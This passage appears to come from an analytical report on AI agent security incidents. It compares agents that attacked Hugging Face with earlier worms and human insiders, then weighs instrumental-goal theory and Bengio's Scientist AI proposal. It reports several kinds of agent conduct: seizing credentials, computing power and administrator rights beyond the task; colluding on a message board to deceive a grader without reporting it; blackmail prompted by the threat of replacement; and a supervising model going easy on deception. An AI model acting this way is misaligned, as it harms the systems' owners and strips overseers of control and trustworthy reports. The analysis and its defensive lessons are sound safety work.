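An earlier program from the research centre Xerox PARC is closer in that no attacker was involved. In 1982 John Shoch and Jon Hupp described a "worm" that spread useful calculations across idle office computers with the owners' consent. One night a copy became corrupted, and by morning it had crashed machines throughout the building, making other people's computers unavailable. So software had already caused unintended security failures, and Anthropic's claim is too strong if it includes accidents of this kind.

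Both worms, however, repeated steps that their programmers had written, in the wrong places or too many times. An engineer could find the cause by reading the code. OpenAI's agents chose a target that nobody had given them and found previously unknown flaws to reach it. Reading the scaffold's code before the test would have shown that the package store was a weak point, but not that the agents would attack Hugging Face.

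### The human insider

Employees, like agents, can choose a target and use legitimate access to reach it. NIST's definition of an insider threat covers harm done through authorised access whether or not the insider means to cause it. That definition fits Anthropic's three examples much better than the definition of an incident does. Companies already limit what each employee can reach, divide sensitive tasks between people, record what employees do and require a second person to approve dangerous actions. In its report, OpenAI says the same principles, including least privilege, isolation and strong authentication, remain vital, and that companies need several independent controls because agents can search for mistakes in any one of them.

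Of the security controls used on human insiders, those that don't depend on the insider's motives should carry over best to AI agents. For example, denying a credential access to a database protects that database whether the credential is used by a thief, a careless employee or an agent. Deterrence carries over worst, because an employee who considers stealing data risks losing a job and a reputation, and perhaps going to prison, whereas an agent has nothing comparable to lose.

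Dividing a task between people works as a safeguard partly because someone looking for an accomplice may approach an honest colleague who reports the plan. METR counted 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% soon joined, and none reported it to a person. Copies of the same model tend to respond alike to the same proposal, so approval by a second copy is probably a much weaker safeguard than approval by a second employee. A different model may be a better reviewer, though models from different developers can share weaknesses.

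Investigating an agent afterwards is also harder than investigating an employee. An employer can interview a suspect and read a few weeks of messages. METR's investigators used about $400,000 worth of computing credits to analyse less than a week of activity, and still read only a small part of it themselves. Insider controls are a sound starting point for agents, but a company that relies on people to notice and report misconduct would need automatic checks instead.

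### What the cases imply about instrumental goals

Omohundro had argued that a capable system with almost any goal would seek resources and protect itself. The Hugging Face agents fit the prediction about resources well. Their goal was as modest as winning at chess, yet they collected credentials, computing power, internet access and administrator rights, often without a definite plan. The agent that first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers was looking for logs from earlier agents, which it reasoned might contain new ideas even if all those agents had failed. It added that it had a large budget and could help the "broader ecosystem".

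Omohundro's prediction about self-preservation fits the evidence less well. Several agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to end their runs, because the results might help other agents deceive the grader. One weighed its remaining budget against the value to the group and apparently decided to go ahead. A defender of Omohundro could reply that the agents shared a goal, so losing one copy was worth the progress. That may be right, but a theory that can explain both self-protection and self-sacrifice needs independent evidence of what the goal was.

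Omohundro also expected such systems to resist outside attempts to change their goals. The agents instead accepted assignments from strangers on an unauthenticated message board, and hundreds dropped earlier projects within hours to join the attack. They seem more like the easily redirected agents in earlier sections than his single-minded chess robot. Social conformity, learned from human text or from training in teamwork, may explain part of their behaviour.

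The incident provides little evidence about resistance to human control. The agents often reasoned about getting past automated checks but rarely about deceiving people. The blackmail experiments are more relevant because the threat of replacement alone could lead models to act against their employer, though the experiments are also the most artificial evidence. The cases support the claim that harmful intermediate aims can arise from a harmless task, but they do not establish that present agents have lasting goals of their own.

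### The proposal for non-agentic AI

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues draw a more radical conclusion from the instrumental-goals argument. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), they argue that agency itself is the source of the danger and that developers should build powerful AI without it. They describe agency as a combination of intelligence, the ability to affect the world and goal-directedness. They propose keeping intelligence, because it makes AI useful, and minimising the other two.

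Their alternative, called Scientist AI, has two parts. One generates theories that could explain the available data, and the other uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system would try to describe the world accurately without trying to bring about any outcome in it. Researchers could use it to develop medicines or test hypotheses. It could also supervise agents by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause serious harm. For example, if the limit were 1% and the estimate were 3%, the scaffold would not carry out the action.

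Objections to this idea predate the proposal. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that people will prefer systems that act for them, because a human who has to approve and carry out each step is slow. He also argued that systems become more capable when they can choose what to look at and what to calculate. The rapid adoption of coding agents supports the first point. A company that offered only non-agentic systems would probably lose customers to one that did not, unless laws or industry agreements restricted both.

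A second reply is that a short program could turn a good enough predictor into an agent. The program would query the predictor for the action most likely to achieve a user's aim, carry out that action and repeat. Scaffolds already do roughly this with standalone language models. Bengio and colleagues accept that people could misuse their system in this way and say that technical design alone would not prevent it. The software around a non-agentic model therefore still needs controls.

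A predictor may also influence what it predicts. If it forecasts a run on a bank, customers who read the forecast may start one. A system rewarded for accuracy could learn to favour self-fulfilling predictions, which would be a form of goal-directed behaviour. Bengio and colleagues want to avoid this by training the system to ignore the effects of its own answers when making predictions, but nobody has demonstrated this in a system as capable as the ones they have in mind.

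The most practical part of the proposal is using a Scientist AI as a supervisor. OpenAI already sells a feature in which a second language model reviews an agent's riskier actions. In preliminary experiments, that reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the Hugging Face runs OpenAI tested, so a supervisor can be useful without being a Scientist AI. But METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol played down a plainly deceptive action by one of the agents, partly because other agents had approved it. A supervisor with no stake in any outcome might avoid such leniency, but it would still have to recognise an attack whose early steps looked like ordinary requests for software.
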